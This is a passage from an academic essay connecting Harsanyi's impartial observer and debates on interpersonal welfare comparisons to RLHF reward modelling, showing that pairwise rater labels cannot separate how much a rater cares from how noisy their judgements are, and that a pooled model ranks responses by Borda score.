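Harsanyi needed only the middle reading, on which the observer takes on a person's position and tastes. He also argued that all observers should agree. He says comparisons would be no problem if everyone had the same utility function, because Carla could then work out how well off Ben is in some position by asking how well off she would be in it. People's utility functions differ, but the differences have causes. Let Rᵢ be a list of the psychological characteristics that explain person i's tastes. These characteristics sum up the effects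 of i's genes, education and experience. Ana's list might record that she knows the subject well and is impatient, and Ben's that he is new to it and anxious.

If the lists are complete, two people with the same R in the same position A must have the same utility. Whatever law turns A and R into utility is then the same for everybody, and we can write

Uᵢ(A) = V(A, Rᵢ).

To use this formula, Carla has to know the law V and the two lists, but she doesn't have to be impatient or anxious herself. Any other observer who knew V and the lists would calculate the same utilities. This is why Harsanyi held that observers' extended preferences are uniform.

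Harsanyi admitted that we know very little about V. In practice each observer uses her own imperfect estimate of it, and he expected occasional significant errors, particularly about people from a very different cultural and social background. On this account Carla and Dev disagree about a fact, so at least one of them is wrong, and more knowledge of psychology would eventually show which.

### Causes and objects

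Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, accepts that one law could describe how causes produce everyone's preferences, but denies that such a law can compare people. In one of his examples, a person's preferences between comfort c and excitement e depend on her age t:

U(c, e; t) = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

As she gets older, comfort counts for more. Multiplying by 100/t gives another function,

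U′(c, e; t) = log c + (100/t − 1) log e.

At each age the two functions rank all combinations of comfort and excitement identically, so they describe the same preferences and the same effect of age on them. But suppose she has 100 units of comfort and 10 of excitement. With base-10 logarithms, U rises from 1.2 at age 20 to 1.5 at age 50, while U′ falls from 6 to 3. Neither change shows whether she would like to be older. Her age affects her preferences, but the functions do not represent any preference about her age. Broome puts a semicolon before t as a reminder of this.

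Now let the two ages stand for two people. If Ana has the psychology of the 20-year-old and Ben that of the 50-year-old, U makes Ben better off with the same comfort and excitement, and U′ makes Ana better off. For VNM utilities, the same reasoning lets us replace V(A, R) with

a(R)V(A, R) + b(R),

where the positive multiplier a and the constant b may depend on R. Harsanyi's derivation left the observer with just such a multiplier and constant for each person. Even a complete science of what causes people's preferences would leave the exchange rate between Ana and Ben open, if preferences were all it explained.

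A defender might reply, as the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm proposed in 1972, that whatever makes two people's preferences differ should be included in what they are choosing between. Kolm argued that once this is done for every difference, their preferences must coincide. Broome answers that he would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with an adviser's values, because an academic has some slight chance of adding to knowledge. He knows that as an adviser he wouldn't care about this, but he does care about it now. He expects an adviser to have the opposite preference. Even when the life he considers includes an adviser's values, he still judges it by his own.

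An observer might try to exclude their own values by rating each life with the values of the person who lives it. The number for Ana's life would then come from the utility function of someone with Ana's psychology, and the number for Ben's from a different function. Comparing the two numbers would be no more meaningful than adding Ana's utilities to Ben's without first fixing an exchange rate.

Mongin objects to a different step in the argument. When Harsanyi defended uniformity in 1977, he replaced preferences with amounts of utility, understood as degrees of satisfaction. Even if V measures satisfaction, and every observer agrees that Ana gets more of it from x than Ben gets from y, it doesn't follow that any of them would rather be Ana. In Mongin's adaptation of a fable by La Fontaine, a rich, worried banker and a poor, lighthearted shoemaker would each prefer the other's life. Each can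 know exactly what the other's life is like, and even predict the other's choices without error, but predicting someone's preference is not the same as having it.

The causal account therefore gives Harsanyi less than he wanted on either interpretation of V. V has no common unit if it summarises preferences, and although it may have one if it measures satisfaction, the observer's preferences then add nothing. Mongin suggests that anyone who accepts such objective comparisons should argue for an ethical view directly, without the impartial observer. A developer could accept this second outcome, because a common unit of satisfaction would let her measure how much Ana and Ben each stood to lose, but she would need evidence of satisfaction beyond people's preferences.

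Broome finds another argument for uniformity mixed in with the causal one, which relies on becoming the other person altogether. If Carla became Ana in every respect, nothing of Carla would remain, so how good this would be for Carla is just how good Ana's life is for Ana. The same goes for Dev, so if being Ana with x would be better for Carla than being Ben with y, it would be better for Dev too. If people prefer what is better for them, Carla and Dev must then agree. Broome accepts everything except this last step. Carla's preference can hardly be what makes Ana's life better than Ben's. At most, then, rational and informed people would prefer whichever life is better, and Broome doubts even this. He thinks no objective scale completely ranks amounts of the different sorts of goods in a life against each other, so he and the financial adviser can weigh these goods differently without either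 being irrational or misinformed.

### One formula for each observer

Without uniformity, Harsanyi's other premises still imply that each observer ranks states by her own average of people's utilities, on scales she has chosen. Mongin calls this the "Many Impartial Observers" theorem. If a developer asked 100 raters to act as observers of the whole group, the developer would get 100 utilitarian formulas, each with its own multipliers for the same 100 people.

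We can't combine the two observers' comparisons of Ana with Ben by averaging their formulas until we have compared the observers, Carla and Dev, with each other. Carla's averages were 0.71 for x and 0.62 for y, and Dev's were 0.75 and 0.81. The mean of the two is 0.73 for x and 0.715 for y, so x ranks higher. But Dev's scale ran from 0 to 1 only by convention. If we double his numbers, y ranks higher, by 1.12 to 1.105.

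Using only the order in which observers rank the extended alternatives avoids this difficulty but brings back a version of Arrow's theorem. In a companion paper, Greaves and Lederman favour rules that drop one of Arrow's conditions, the requirement to judge each pair by people's rankings of that pair alone. A developer could also appoint one observer, but then she would have to justify her choice to the raters. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve asks that a public standard of welfare count, as far as is reasonable, what each person wants for herself, weighted by the relative importance she gives it. Carla and Dev both respect Ana's and Ben's preferences about their own lives but still disagree about whose stake is larger.

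Adler expects observers to differ and tries to build comparisons from what they share. He also replaces the empathy of Harsanyi's observer, who imagines herself in another person's place, with sympathy, meaning care and concern for that person. If a child is about to fall down a well, someone who empathises imagines the child's fear, which even a sadist could do, while someone who sympathises wants the child to be safe. To compare two outcomes for Ana, Adler's observer asks which she would prefer if she cared only about Ana. She doesn't have to imagine being Ana, so it doesn't matter if Ana has attributes the observer could not possibly have. Caring only about Ana also excludes preferences unrelated to Ana's good, such as a wish to see the guilty punished.

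This method cannot compare Ana with Ben, because nobody can care only about Ana and only about Ben at the same time. Adler instead has the observer judge directly which of the two would be better off. He then considers a Pooling Rule, under which Ana in one state is at least as well off as Ben in another exactly when every observer ranks them that way. If some observers rank Ana strictly higher and others rank Ben strictly higher, the two cannot be compared.

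Reading Carla's and Dev's earlier numbers as judgements of well-being shows how much the rule leaves undecided.

| Comparison | Carla | Dev | Pooling Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana with x, Ben with x | Ana better off | Ana better off | Ana better off |
| Ana with x, Ben with y | Ana better off | Ben better off | not comparable |
| Ana with y, Ben with x | Ana better off | Ben better off | not comparable |
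| Ana with y, Ben with y | Ana better off | Ben better off | not comparable |

The same rule gives no answer when we apply it to the differences the developer needs to compare. Switching from x to y lowers Ana's utility by 0.36 and raises Ben's by 0.18 on Carla's scale, but lowers Ana's by 0.18 and raises Ben's by 0.30 on Dev's. A third observer could not help, because under this rule an extra observer can only remove comparisons. Adler thinks this may be acceptable, because if facts about well-being consist in what informed observers agree on, there is no fact where they disagree.

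Greaves and Lederman object that Adler's judgements about who is better off are beliefs, so he has given up trying to derive comparisons from preferences. This is a serious objection for someone who thinks well-being is only the satisfaction of preferences. A developer isn't committed to that view and could ask Carla for her beliefs. The account also explains well-being by judgements about well-being, but this doesn't seem fatal. Adler compares it to explaining redness by what looks red to normal observers. The developer's difficulty is that Carla and Dev disagree, and the rule then gives her no answer.

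### Observers who keep their own ideals

Consideration of Others requires rational people who imagine being Ben to follow Ben's preferences. Greaves and Lederman develop an example of Broome's to show that they need not. Olga values intellectual achievement more than high earnings, and Neil has the opposite priorities. Like Broome, Olga would rather be an academic with an academic's tastes than a banker with a banker's tastes. She might also think so little of a banker's priorities that, if she had to have them, she would rather they were frustrated. She would then prefer working as an academic with a banker's tastes to working as a banker with those tastes. This violates Consideration of Others, but Olga has made no factual or logical mistake.

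If observers can be like Olga, an apparently harmless way of combining their rankings runs in a circle. Here is Greaves and Lederman's argument with Ana and Ben as the only two observers. Ana thinks short responses are better for everyone, including people who dislike them, and Ben thinks the same about long ones. They agree that a long response is less of a burden to Ana, who reads quickly, and that a short one is less of a loss to Ben, who has a colleague to ask. From best to worst, their rankings are:

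- Ana: Ben with x, Ana with x, Ana with y, Ben with y.
- Ben: Ana with y, Ben with y, Ben with x, Ana with x.

Each observer's ranking is consistent. But suppose we let each person decide which response is better for them, and accept any comparison on which both observers agree. Ana with x is then better off than Ana with y, because Ana prefers x. Ana with y is better off than Ben with y, because both observers say so. Ben with y is better off than Ben with x, because Ben prefers y. Ben with x is better off than Ana with x, because both observers say so. These comparisons form a cycle, so no scale can represent them.

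Consideration of Others prevents the circle by forbidding Ana to rank Ben with x above Ben with y. Greaves and Lederman consider two reasons why rational people might obey it. The first is that a rational, informed person never ranks two lives against the facts about which is better, even though preferences ground those facts. If two such people have opposite strict preferences about a pair of lives, there can then be no fact about which is better. In a country of ordinary size, someone will disagree with almost any comparison between people, so there are almost no facts about who is better off. The second is that ideal preferences match the facts exactly. Everyone then agrees, but the explanation is circular, since the facts are whatever rational people prefer and rational people are those whose preferences match the facts. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that one plus one equals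 two because rational agents believe it, and then defining rational agents as those with true beliefs about arithmetic.

They conclude that someone who identifies well-being with satisfied preferences should base comparisons on something else, perhaps the structure of each person's ranking or strength of desire taken as a basic fact. Their argument is a weaker objection to Harsanyi's observer, because the observer's deference to Ben was always a moral stipulation. A developer could likewise instruct Carla to follow Ben's tastes when she imagines being Ben, but Carla still would not know how much weight to give Ben's tastes against Ana's.

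### The sceptic

Economists had doubted interpersonal comparisons long before anyone wrote about extended preferences. Harsanyi names Lionel Robbins, writing in 1932, as a very influential opponent of the idea that such comparisons could be meaningful. The usual reason for doubt is that we can each introspect only on our own mind and have very indirect information about anyone else's. Harsanyi replies that a comparison can easily be mistaken without being meaningless. He thinks writers influenced by logical positivism have greatly exaggerated the difficulty of comparing how ordinary goods and the common pleasures and calamities of life affect different people.

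Some examples make wholesale scepticism hard to believe. Greaves and Lederman observe that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, and that the difference between them was greater than the benefit a child gets from an extra scoop of ice cream. In *Extended preferences*, Broome (1998) is so sure that people's well-being is comparable that he argues ordinalism must be false because it rules out such comparisons. Ordinalism here is the doctrine that information about well-being can come only from preferences.

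These examples are persuasive because the differences are enormous, so they tell us little about close cases. Harsanyi's reply is also incomplete. An estimate of V can be mistaken only if there is a correct V, and Broome's argument about causes showed that many versions of V fit people's preferences equally well. Harsanyi has to say that utility is a real quantity in people's minds and that their choices are only partial evidence of it. This view is respectable and probably the common-sense one, but it is not much use to a developer who has only choices to work with, since she is in the ordinalist's position whether or not she accepts ordinalism.

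### Abstract art and the tone of an answer

Harsanyi accepted that we may be unable to make some comparisons between people. Suppose some people claim to get great enjoyment from an esoteric form of abstract art that he does not enjoy, despite his best efforts to understand it. He may have no way to tell whether they really enjoy it that much or are deceiving themselves. He thought it fortunate that very few moral and political decisions depend on such cases.

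His difficulty there is that he cannot estimate V for the admirers from his own experience, and nobody knows enough psychology to calculate it. Even if a reliable test showed that their enjoyment was intense, he might still prefer not to be one of them because he thinks the art is empty, just as Olga would not want a banker's life even with a banker's tastes. He could know how much they enjoy the art and still disagree with them about whether such enjoyment is worth having.

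Raters can also disagree about tone. Suppose someone tells a language model that her shop has lost money for three years and asks whether to close it. Ana and Ben rate two answers that give the same advice, one in its first line and the other after a gentle lead-up. Ana finds the gentle answer tiresome, and Ben finds the direct one hurtful. If Carla imagines herself in each of their positions but keeps her own tastes, she will choose the tone she prefers both times. If she takes on their tastes as well, she has to weigh Ana's impatience against Ben's hurt. This is easier than judging the admirers of the art, because Carla has presumably been both impatient and hurt, even if tone has never been the cause.

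Carla's ideals can still affect the multiplier she gives a person's life, even if they are not allowed to affect how she orders the outcomes within it. She may believe, for example, that adults should want to hear bad news plainly. Consideration of Others requires her to accept that the gentle answer is better for Ben, but nothing in Harsanyi's premises stops her from treating Ben's hurt as a small matter and Ana's impatience as a large one because of her belief about bad news.

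Responses are in some respects easier to compare than lives. Carla only needs to imagine reading one answer with Ben's tastes, without imagining that she had his childhood, so questions of personal identity hardly arise. The rest of Ana's and Ben's lives also stays the same whichever answer each of them gets, so Carla can ignore whether Ben is better off than Ana overall and compare only what the answer changes.

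But she may need to know about their lives to do this. Dev gave Ben the larger multiplier because Ben would act on the advice, a fact that appears in neither response. A whole life matters a good deal to whoever lives it, but an answer may be important to one reader and trivial to another. The clear cases in the philosophical literature mostly involve gaps as large as that between a queen and a slave, and a change of tone rarely makes so large a difference.

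The less lopsided the case, the more precise Carla has to be. In the original example, she could choose x if she was confident that Ben's multiplier was less than twice Ana's. If the switch to y gained Ben 0.55 on his own scale instead of 0.3, x would be right only if his multiplier was less than about 1.09 times Ana's, and it is hard to believe that anyone can judge other people's feelings so finely. Random errors in these judgements would tend to cancel out over thousands of prompts. But Harsanyi most expected errors about people whose background differs greatly from the observer's, and those would not cancel out if they always ran in the same direction.

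## What one rater's comparisons reveal, and what they leave open

Carla has to guess how much the tone of an answer matters to Ben. His own labels seem like better evidence, since he is the one affected. To see how much they could reveal, suppose the developer has the best data that pairwise labelling can provide. The developer knows who gave each label, and every rater will compare any two responses as many times as asked, judging afresh each time.

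Knowing who gave each label is a large advantage. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) survey methods of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for the training procedure described earlier. They report Qin and colleagues' result that pairwise labels from a mixed group are not enough to identify which types of rater the group contains.

### A separate graph for each rater

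Harsanyi's observer ranks extended alternatives, which here are items that each pair a response with a rater. Three responses (x, y and z) and two raters (Ana and Ben) make six items. We can draw a line between two items whenever a label compares them. Ana's labels connect her three items with one another, and Ben's labels connect his. No line joins Ana's items to Ben's, because nobody has chosen between being Ana with x and being Ben with y.

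Statisticians call this a comparison graph, and here it has two separate pieces. Bong and Rinaldo point out in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) that no amount of data can then rank an item in one piece against an item in another. The probability of all the labels together is the probability of Ana's labels times the probability of Ben's, and each factor depends only on the gaps between one person's scores. Adding 10 to all of Ben's scores changes neither factor. With a thousand raters, the graph would have a thousand pieces, and the scores in each could be shifted by a different constant without changing the probability of the labels.

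Zermelo in 1929 and Ford in 1957 proved exactly when best-fitting scores exist and are unique except for an added constant, which statisticians can remove by requiring the scores to sum to zero. For every way of dividing the items into two non-empty groups, some item in the first group must have beaten some item in the second. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates this condition in terms of paths. If an arrow runs from each item to every item it has beaten at least once, it must be possible to follow arrows from any item to any other. With Ana's items in one group and Ben's in the other, the condition fails whatever the labels are.

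The condition can also fail within Ana's own piece. Suppose she compares x with y ten times and picks x every time. A gap of 3 gives those ten labels a probability of 0.62, and a gap of 5 gives them a probability of 0.94. A larger gap always fits better, so no gap fits best. A perfectly consistent rater reveals the order of her preferences but not the size of any gap between them, because the developer can learn about size only from the occasions when she contradicts herself.

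There are two accounts of where the contradictions come from. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the usual interpretation, in which each rater would always give the same answer to the same question, and the randomness comes from which rater the developer happens to ask. If so, once we record who gave each answer, each person's data is only a ranking, which gives us ordinal utility. To get more than ordinal utility from Ana's comparisons, we have to assume that her own answers vary.

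### Comparisons across prompts

Raters normally compare two responses to the same prompt, so even Ana's items split further, into one piece per prompt. Any term that depends only on the prompt cancels when the model subtracts one score from the other. Raheja and Pochhi describe a training method, Direct Preference Optimization, that uses this cancellation to remove a quantity that would be hard to compute. A term that depends only on the rater cancels in the same way.

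Suppose Ana rates answers to a tax question and answers to a request for a film recommendation. Her labels can show how far apart the good and bad answers to each prompt are, but not whether a good film answer is worth more to her than a good tax answer. The developer could ask her to choose between a tax answer and a film answer. Sun and colleagues find no theoretical reason to keep comparisons within one prompt. They prove that, for a broad class of score distributions, responses to different prompts are further apart on average than responses to the same prompt, which makes the labels more accurate.

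Such questions would put all of Ana's responses on one scale with a single free constant. They would also provide a check on her noise. The gaps around any loop of responses should sum to zero, for example from the good tax answer to the bad one, then to the bad film answer, the good film answer and back to the start. If they do not, Ana may be answering more carelessly about one topic than the other. But all these comparisons are between things that happen to Ana, so none of them connects her piece of the graph to Ben's.

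So far the developer has lost only the constants, which she doesn't need to rank responses by average utility. The model gives Ana's and Ben's gaps in log-odds, which looks like a common unit. If it were one, the developer could add the gaps and ignore the missing lines in the graph.

### Utility divided by noise

To see what the log-odds contain, suppose that rater i forms a noisy impression of each response. Her impression of x is uᵢ(x) plus a random error, her impression of y is uᵢ(y) plus another, and she picks whichever response makes the better impression. The errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve whose spread is her noise scale, sᵢ. The difference between two such errors has a logistic distribution, which gives

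Pᵢ(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y))/sᵢ).

Solving for the log-odds gives

ln(Pᵢ / (1 − Pᵢ)) = (uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)) / sᵢ.

A rater's labels determine only her utilities divided by her noise scale, up to an additive constant. If we double both her utilities and her noise scale, the probability of each label stays the same.

The Bradley-Terry formula given earlier omits s because modellers usually set it to 1. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists this among the assumptions under which a more general model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Sun and colleagues write that the noise constants can be "absorbed in the utility values". Setting s to 1 is harmless when there is only one scale to set. Course slides from the Transport and Mobility Laboratory at the Swiss university EPFL also set the logit model's scale parameter to 1, but warn that a parameter may exist even if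 we cannot identify it.

Suppose 70 percent of raters are like Ana and 30 percent are like Ben. Ana picks x 73 percent of the time, so if we set her noise scale to 1, her gap in favour of x is +1. Ben picks x 1.8 percent of the time, so his log-odds of picking x are −4. At least two explanations fit his choices exactly.

| Account of Ben | Ben's gap | Ben's noise scale | Chance that Ben picks x | Average gap over all raters |
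|---|---|---|---|---|
| He cares a great deal | −4 | 1 | 1.8% | −0.50 |
| He cares little but judges precisely | −0.5 | 1/8 | 1.8% | +0.55 |

If Ben cares a great deal, the average gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, and the developer should choose y. If he is a precise judge with a mild preference, the gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55, and she should choose x. The better choice switches from y to x when Ben's noise scale falls below about 0.58 of Ana's. A million more labels would measure the 1.8 percent more exactly, but they wouldn't show which account is right, because both predict that figure.

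Carla and Dev disagreed about whether Ben's multiplier was more than twice Ana's. The noise scale sᵢ plays the same role here as those multipliers. Multiplying the log-odds by sᵢ turns them into utilities, but the labels do not contain sᵢ.

The same confounding appears in a calculation that Sun and colleagues make for a different purpose. They calculate how often raters correctly label two random responses to a prompt when the responses' scores follow a bell curve. The answer depends on the rater's ability, β, which is an inverse noise scale, and on the spread of the scores, σ, but only through the product β²σ². Raters label 67.5 percent of pairs correctly when the product is 1, and 77.8 percent when it is 4. A developer can therefore improve her data by either hiring better raters or collecting more varied responses. But a rater who is 77.8 percent accurate could have twice the ability of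 one who is 67.5 percent accurate, or could see responses that are twice as far apart in value.

Machine-learning papers that model raters individually have to fix the scale. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives each annotator a separate utility function but assumes the same noise scale for all of them. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) gives each simulated user a temperature (another name for the noise scale) and a set of weights on several qualities of a response. It makes the weights sum to one to remove the ambiguity between weights and temperature, so a user who cared twice as much about every quality would get the same weights and half the temperature. Both choices make it possible to fit the model, but they also settle an ethical question about whose preferences count for more.

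### What choice modellers can and cannot separate

Economists and market researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. When they fit similar models to people's choices between products, a group of customers can seem more sensitive to price only because its members answered more consistently.

Suppose the scores depend on measurable qualities, and the fitted model gives Ana a weight of 1 on warmth and 2 on detail, and another rater, Eve, weights of 2 and 4. Eve's weights are double Ana's, so she may care twice as much about both qualities or have half as much noise. Ben's weights are 3 on warmth and 1 on detail. No single multiplier turns Ana's weights into his, so his tastes must differ from hers. We can learn from the labels how each person trades warmth against detail, because the noise scale cancels from the ratio of that person's two weights.

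It is an empirical question how much of the variation between people is like Eve's. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes researchers who argue that much of the apparent variation in taste is a pure scale effect, meaning that some consumers choose more randomly than others. The paper develops a model that allows for variation in both taste and scale, and compares it with simpler models on ten data sets. If those researchers are right about raters too, it would be a serious mistake to treat every difference in fitted gaps as a difference in how much people care.

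Davis, Burton and Kragt explain that modellers can estimate the relative noise of two groups when the groups have the same underlying preferences and differ only in the variance of their errors. If Eve had Ana's utilities, her doubled weights would show that she had half the noise. They also cite Hess and Rose's warning that when both tastes and noise vary, it may be impossible to tell the two apart, even with a model that includes both.

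Ana and Ben want opposite things, so the developer can't assume that they share one utility function. She could calibrate their noise by assuming that they have equal stakes in a few test questions, such as whether a recipe should list the right oven temperature, but that assumption is already a comparison between people, and it doesn't come from the labels. The calibration would then apply that comparison to every other question.

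### What a unit of log-odds measures

Even if we knew that Ana and Ben had the same noise scale, we still wouldn't know whether a gap in log-odds measured how much a rater cared.

When two responses are identical except that one repeats a word by mistake, Ben picks the clean version 99 times out of 100. He finds it hard to choose between two answers to the shop owner's question from earlier, one advising her to close and the other to carry on, and he picks the first only 60 percent of the time, even though the choice would matter enormously to him if the shop were his. The log-odds are about 4.6 for the repeated word and 0.4 for the shop. If these are taken as utilities, they imply that the repeated word matters to Ben more than eleven times as much as the advice.

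The log-odds here measure discriminability, or how reliably a person can tell which of two things is better. Strength of preference is how much better the person thinks it is. The two often go together, and Sun and colleagues, citing psychological research, explicitly assume that annotators find it harder to tell two items apart when their true scores are closer. That is reasonable for two essays that differ only in quality of argument, but it fails when a trivial difference is obvious or an important one is hard to judge.

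Ben's noise is probably much lower when he looks for repeated words than when he weighs business advice, as a defender could point out. But if the noise scale can differ for every pair of responses, any probability above one half is consistent with any positive gap, and we can infer only the order of Ben's preferences from his labels.

The developer can test part of the assumption. If Ana's log-odds are 1 for x over y and 1 for y over z, a constant noise scale implies log-odds of 2 for x over z, so she should pick x in 88 percent of those comparisons. If she picks it 99 percent of the time, the model is wrong. But passing the test wouldn't establish that the numbers measure how much she cares, because a scale of how easily people can tell responses apart by length might pass it too.

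Pairwise labels also leave open a rater's attitude to risk, because they involve no gambles, whereas Harsanyi's argument concerns VNM utilities. On Ana's VNM scale, y was at 0.4, with z at 0 and x at 1. If her log-odds of choosing x over y and y over z were equal, her labels would put y at 0.5. The two numbers could both be correct, because the first comes from the gambles she would accept and the second from how often she changes her answer.

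This affects training, because a language model does not give the same response every time. A model that produces x half the time and z half the time gives Ana a lottery. The lottery is worth 0.5 by her VNM utilities and y for certain is worth 0.4, so she prefers the lottery. The two are equally good by her log-odds. Standard training maximises the expected score, apart from a penalty for changing the model, so it uses the fitted scores as if they were VNM utilities.

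### Reward models that take the rater into account

Harsanyi thought one psychological law, V(A, R), could give everyone's utility from their position A and their characteristics R. Some recent reward models have the same form. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes one that uses two networks. The first, the encoder, turns a handful of labels from one user into a probability distribution over z, a hidden list of numbers that summarises the user's tastes. The second computes a score r(x, z) for response x, so the same response can have different scores for different users. Training adjusts both networks to make each user's labels as probable as possible while keeping the distribution of z close to a fixed starting distribution. The method needs several labels from the same person but no personal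 information.

They report that these models outperform earlier methods by 10 to 25 percent on language data where users disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) similarly uses one set of a user's comparisons to infer her preferences and a separate set to compute her personalised rewards. So a network can learn that Ana likes short answers and Ben likes long ones. The developer still has to ask whether r(x, z) also puts their preferences on a common scale.

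Suppose we replace r(x, z) with a(z)r(x, z) + b(z), where a(z) is positive, and let each user's noise scale be a(z) instead of 1. The log-odds become

[a(z)r(x, z) + b(z) − a(z)r(y, z) − b(z)] / a(z) = r(x, z) − r(y, z).

Nothing observable has changed. The constant b(z) cancels because the same rater is on both sides of every comparison, and the multiplier a(z) can't be separated from the noise scale. The terms a(z) and b(z) are the multiplier and constant from Broome's objection to Harsanyi's law, with z in place of R.

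Because the model fixes the noise scale at 1, enough data will determine the gaps between each user's scores, but it is unclear whether those gaps measure how strongly the user prefers a response or how consistently they choose it. The data don't determine the overall level of each user's scores. If the network gives Ana's favourite response a score of 3.2 and Ben's a score of 1.1, it doesn't follow that Ana is better off, because the labels would fit equally well if all of Ben's scores were 5 points higher. The levels the network ends up with depend on its starting values and the details of its training.

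Giving the network better information about the raters wouldn't make their utilities comparable. Harsanyi's R was meant to be complete, whereas z summarises only a few choices. Adding a rater's age, occupation and full psychological profile would probably help the model predict new labels more accurately. But the algebra is the same however complete the description is, as long as the only evidence about her utility is which of two responses she picks for herself.

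Poddar and colleagues say that binary comparisons inherently lack information about the scale of rewards, so the learned scores can have vastly different scales for different users. They worry that this makes it harder to train a language model on many users' rewards at once, and they use a pairwise classification scheme to keep the rewards within bounds. For their purpose this is a technical matter, since each user gets responses suited to her and nobody has to trade Ana's interests against Ben's. But if a developer used the bounded scores to choose one response for both of them, the bounds would determine how much weight Ana's interests got relative to Ben's.

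### Whether the labels are preferences

So far we have assumed that Ana has a stable utility for each response and that her labels vary only because of random error. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that this assumption is often false. They draw on decades of survey research, which found that people answer questions they have no opinion about, make up preferences on the spot and interpret the same question differently.

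Ghafouri and colleagues searched two data sets for raters who had contradicted themselves. In PRISM, people scored responses from language models, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful prompts were, both out of 100. The researchers used a language-processing model to find pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

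| Data set | Inconsistent pairs | Share of all pairs | Median rater's own share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 136 of 683 | 19.9% | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 240 of 673 | 35.7% | 36.7% |

PRISM's median and overall share are an odd combination. If the median covers every rater with at least one pair to compare, the raters who supplied the most pairs must have been far more consistent than the rest. The overall share is probably the more reliable measure of how often people contradict themselves.

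Some contradictions are hard to explain as considered judgements. One person scored the same exchange, in which a user writes "Hello" and the model offers to help, three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 for harm, and the same request in different words at 0. In PluriHarms, 16.7 percent of the scores for equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points, though the analysis of wording used only seven pairs of prompts.

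Ghafouri and colleagues also classified 44 cases from PRISM in which a person had scored an identical exchange inconsistently. They judged 25 to be "non-attitudes", where the person had no real opinion, and 14 to be preferences constructed on the spot. They attributed four to measurement faults, such as careless reading, and one to a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions help explain why people contradict themselves, but because the sample included only inconsistent cases, they can't be used to estimate how many labels overall lack a preference behind them.

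In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores averaging 13.19 points higher than the less consistent half, and leaving out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. The scale may explain part of this, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself. Still, the inconsistency did not cancel out, as it should have if a developer could dismiss it as random error.

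These were scores, so they don't translate directly into noise scales for pairwise labels. Scores also wouldn't give the developer the common unit she lacks. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) points out that, on the same scale from 0 to 100, one person may use only 0 to 10 and another only 90 to 100.

But the findings make the noise scale harder to interpret. A rater with exactly Ben's preferences who paid attention only half the time and otherwise clicked at random would pick y 74.1 percent of the time, compared with Ben's 98.2 percent. The fitted gap would shrink from 4 to about 1.05. A developer who reads gaps as utilities would then give the inattentive rater roughly a quarter of Ben's influence, although both care equally. Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, so screening for carelessness would not remove the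 problem.

They accept that some variation is informative, and they regard a rater's picking one response in 75 percent of contexts as a weak preference that a developer may reasonably train on. They deny that a better noise model could handle everything else, because a rater without an opinion should not be counted in the same way as one whose opinion depends on the wording. Comparisons between people face an additional obstacle. A model can include a noise parameter for each rater, but the labels cannot determine it separately from how much that rater cares.

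Even a rater's consistent labels may not express their own preferences, because developers often ask raters to judge by criteria such as helpfulness or harmlessness. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Ana and Ben could therefore have the same tastes and still disagree about a gentle answer because they interpret the question differently. Repeating the question would not expose this, since each would interpret it the same way every time.

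A rater following such an instruction may also be thinking of someone else. If Ana prefers x for herself but labels y as more helpful for a beginner, she is comparing how well x and y would serve the same beginner. Her label is evidence of what she believes is good for beginners, but it doesn't involve comparing one person with another. If she asks which response is more helpful to users in general, she has to weigh what beginners would gain against what experts would lose, as Carla weighed Ben against Ana. Her label then depends on a comparison between people, but the developer sees only which response won, not the multipliers she used.

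## What a single model fitted to all raters computes

When the developer deletes the raters' names, the separate pieces of the comparison graph become connected. "Ana with x" and "Ben with x" become a single item, x, and both raters' labels about x now apply to that item. A pooled model therefore gives each response one score. This amounts to treating being Ana with x and being Ben with x as equally good, a comparison that neither rater made.

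The pooled scores might still rank responses as the impartial observer would. For the most favorable case, suppose that all raters have the same noise scale and that a gap in log-odds measures how much a rater cares. The developer can then compare Ana's utilities with Ben's, which their labels alone did not allow, and she only needs the pooled model to compute the average utility of each response.

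### Borda scores

We can work out the scores the pooled model assigns if the developer has unlimited labels and the model can give each response any score. Let p(x, z) be the share of all raters' comparisons of x and z that x wins. The developer draws two responses at random for each comparison, and D(z) is the chance of drawing z.

The labels that compare x with z contribute an average loss of

−p(x, z) ln σ(g) − (1 − p(x, z)) ln(1 − σ(g)),

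where g is the gap r(x) − r(z) and σ is the logistic function. If we raise x's score slightly, this loss changes at the rate σ(g) − p(x, z), which is the win rate the model predicts for x minus the actual one. At the best fit, no small change to x's score helps, so these differences must cancel when we add them up over all rivals, each counted as often as it appears:

Σ D(z) σ(r(x) − r(z)) = Σ D(z) p(x, z).

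The right-hand side is x's Borda score, the chance that x beats a randomly drawn rival. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of the fitted score r(x) for every response x. So the pooled model ranks responses by their Borda scores.

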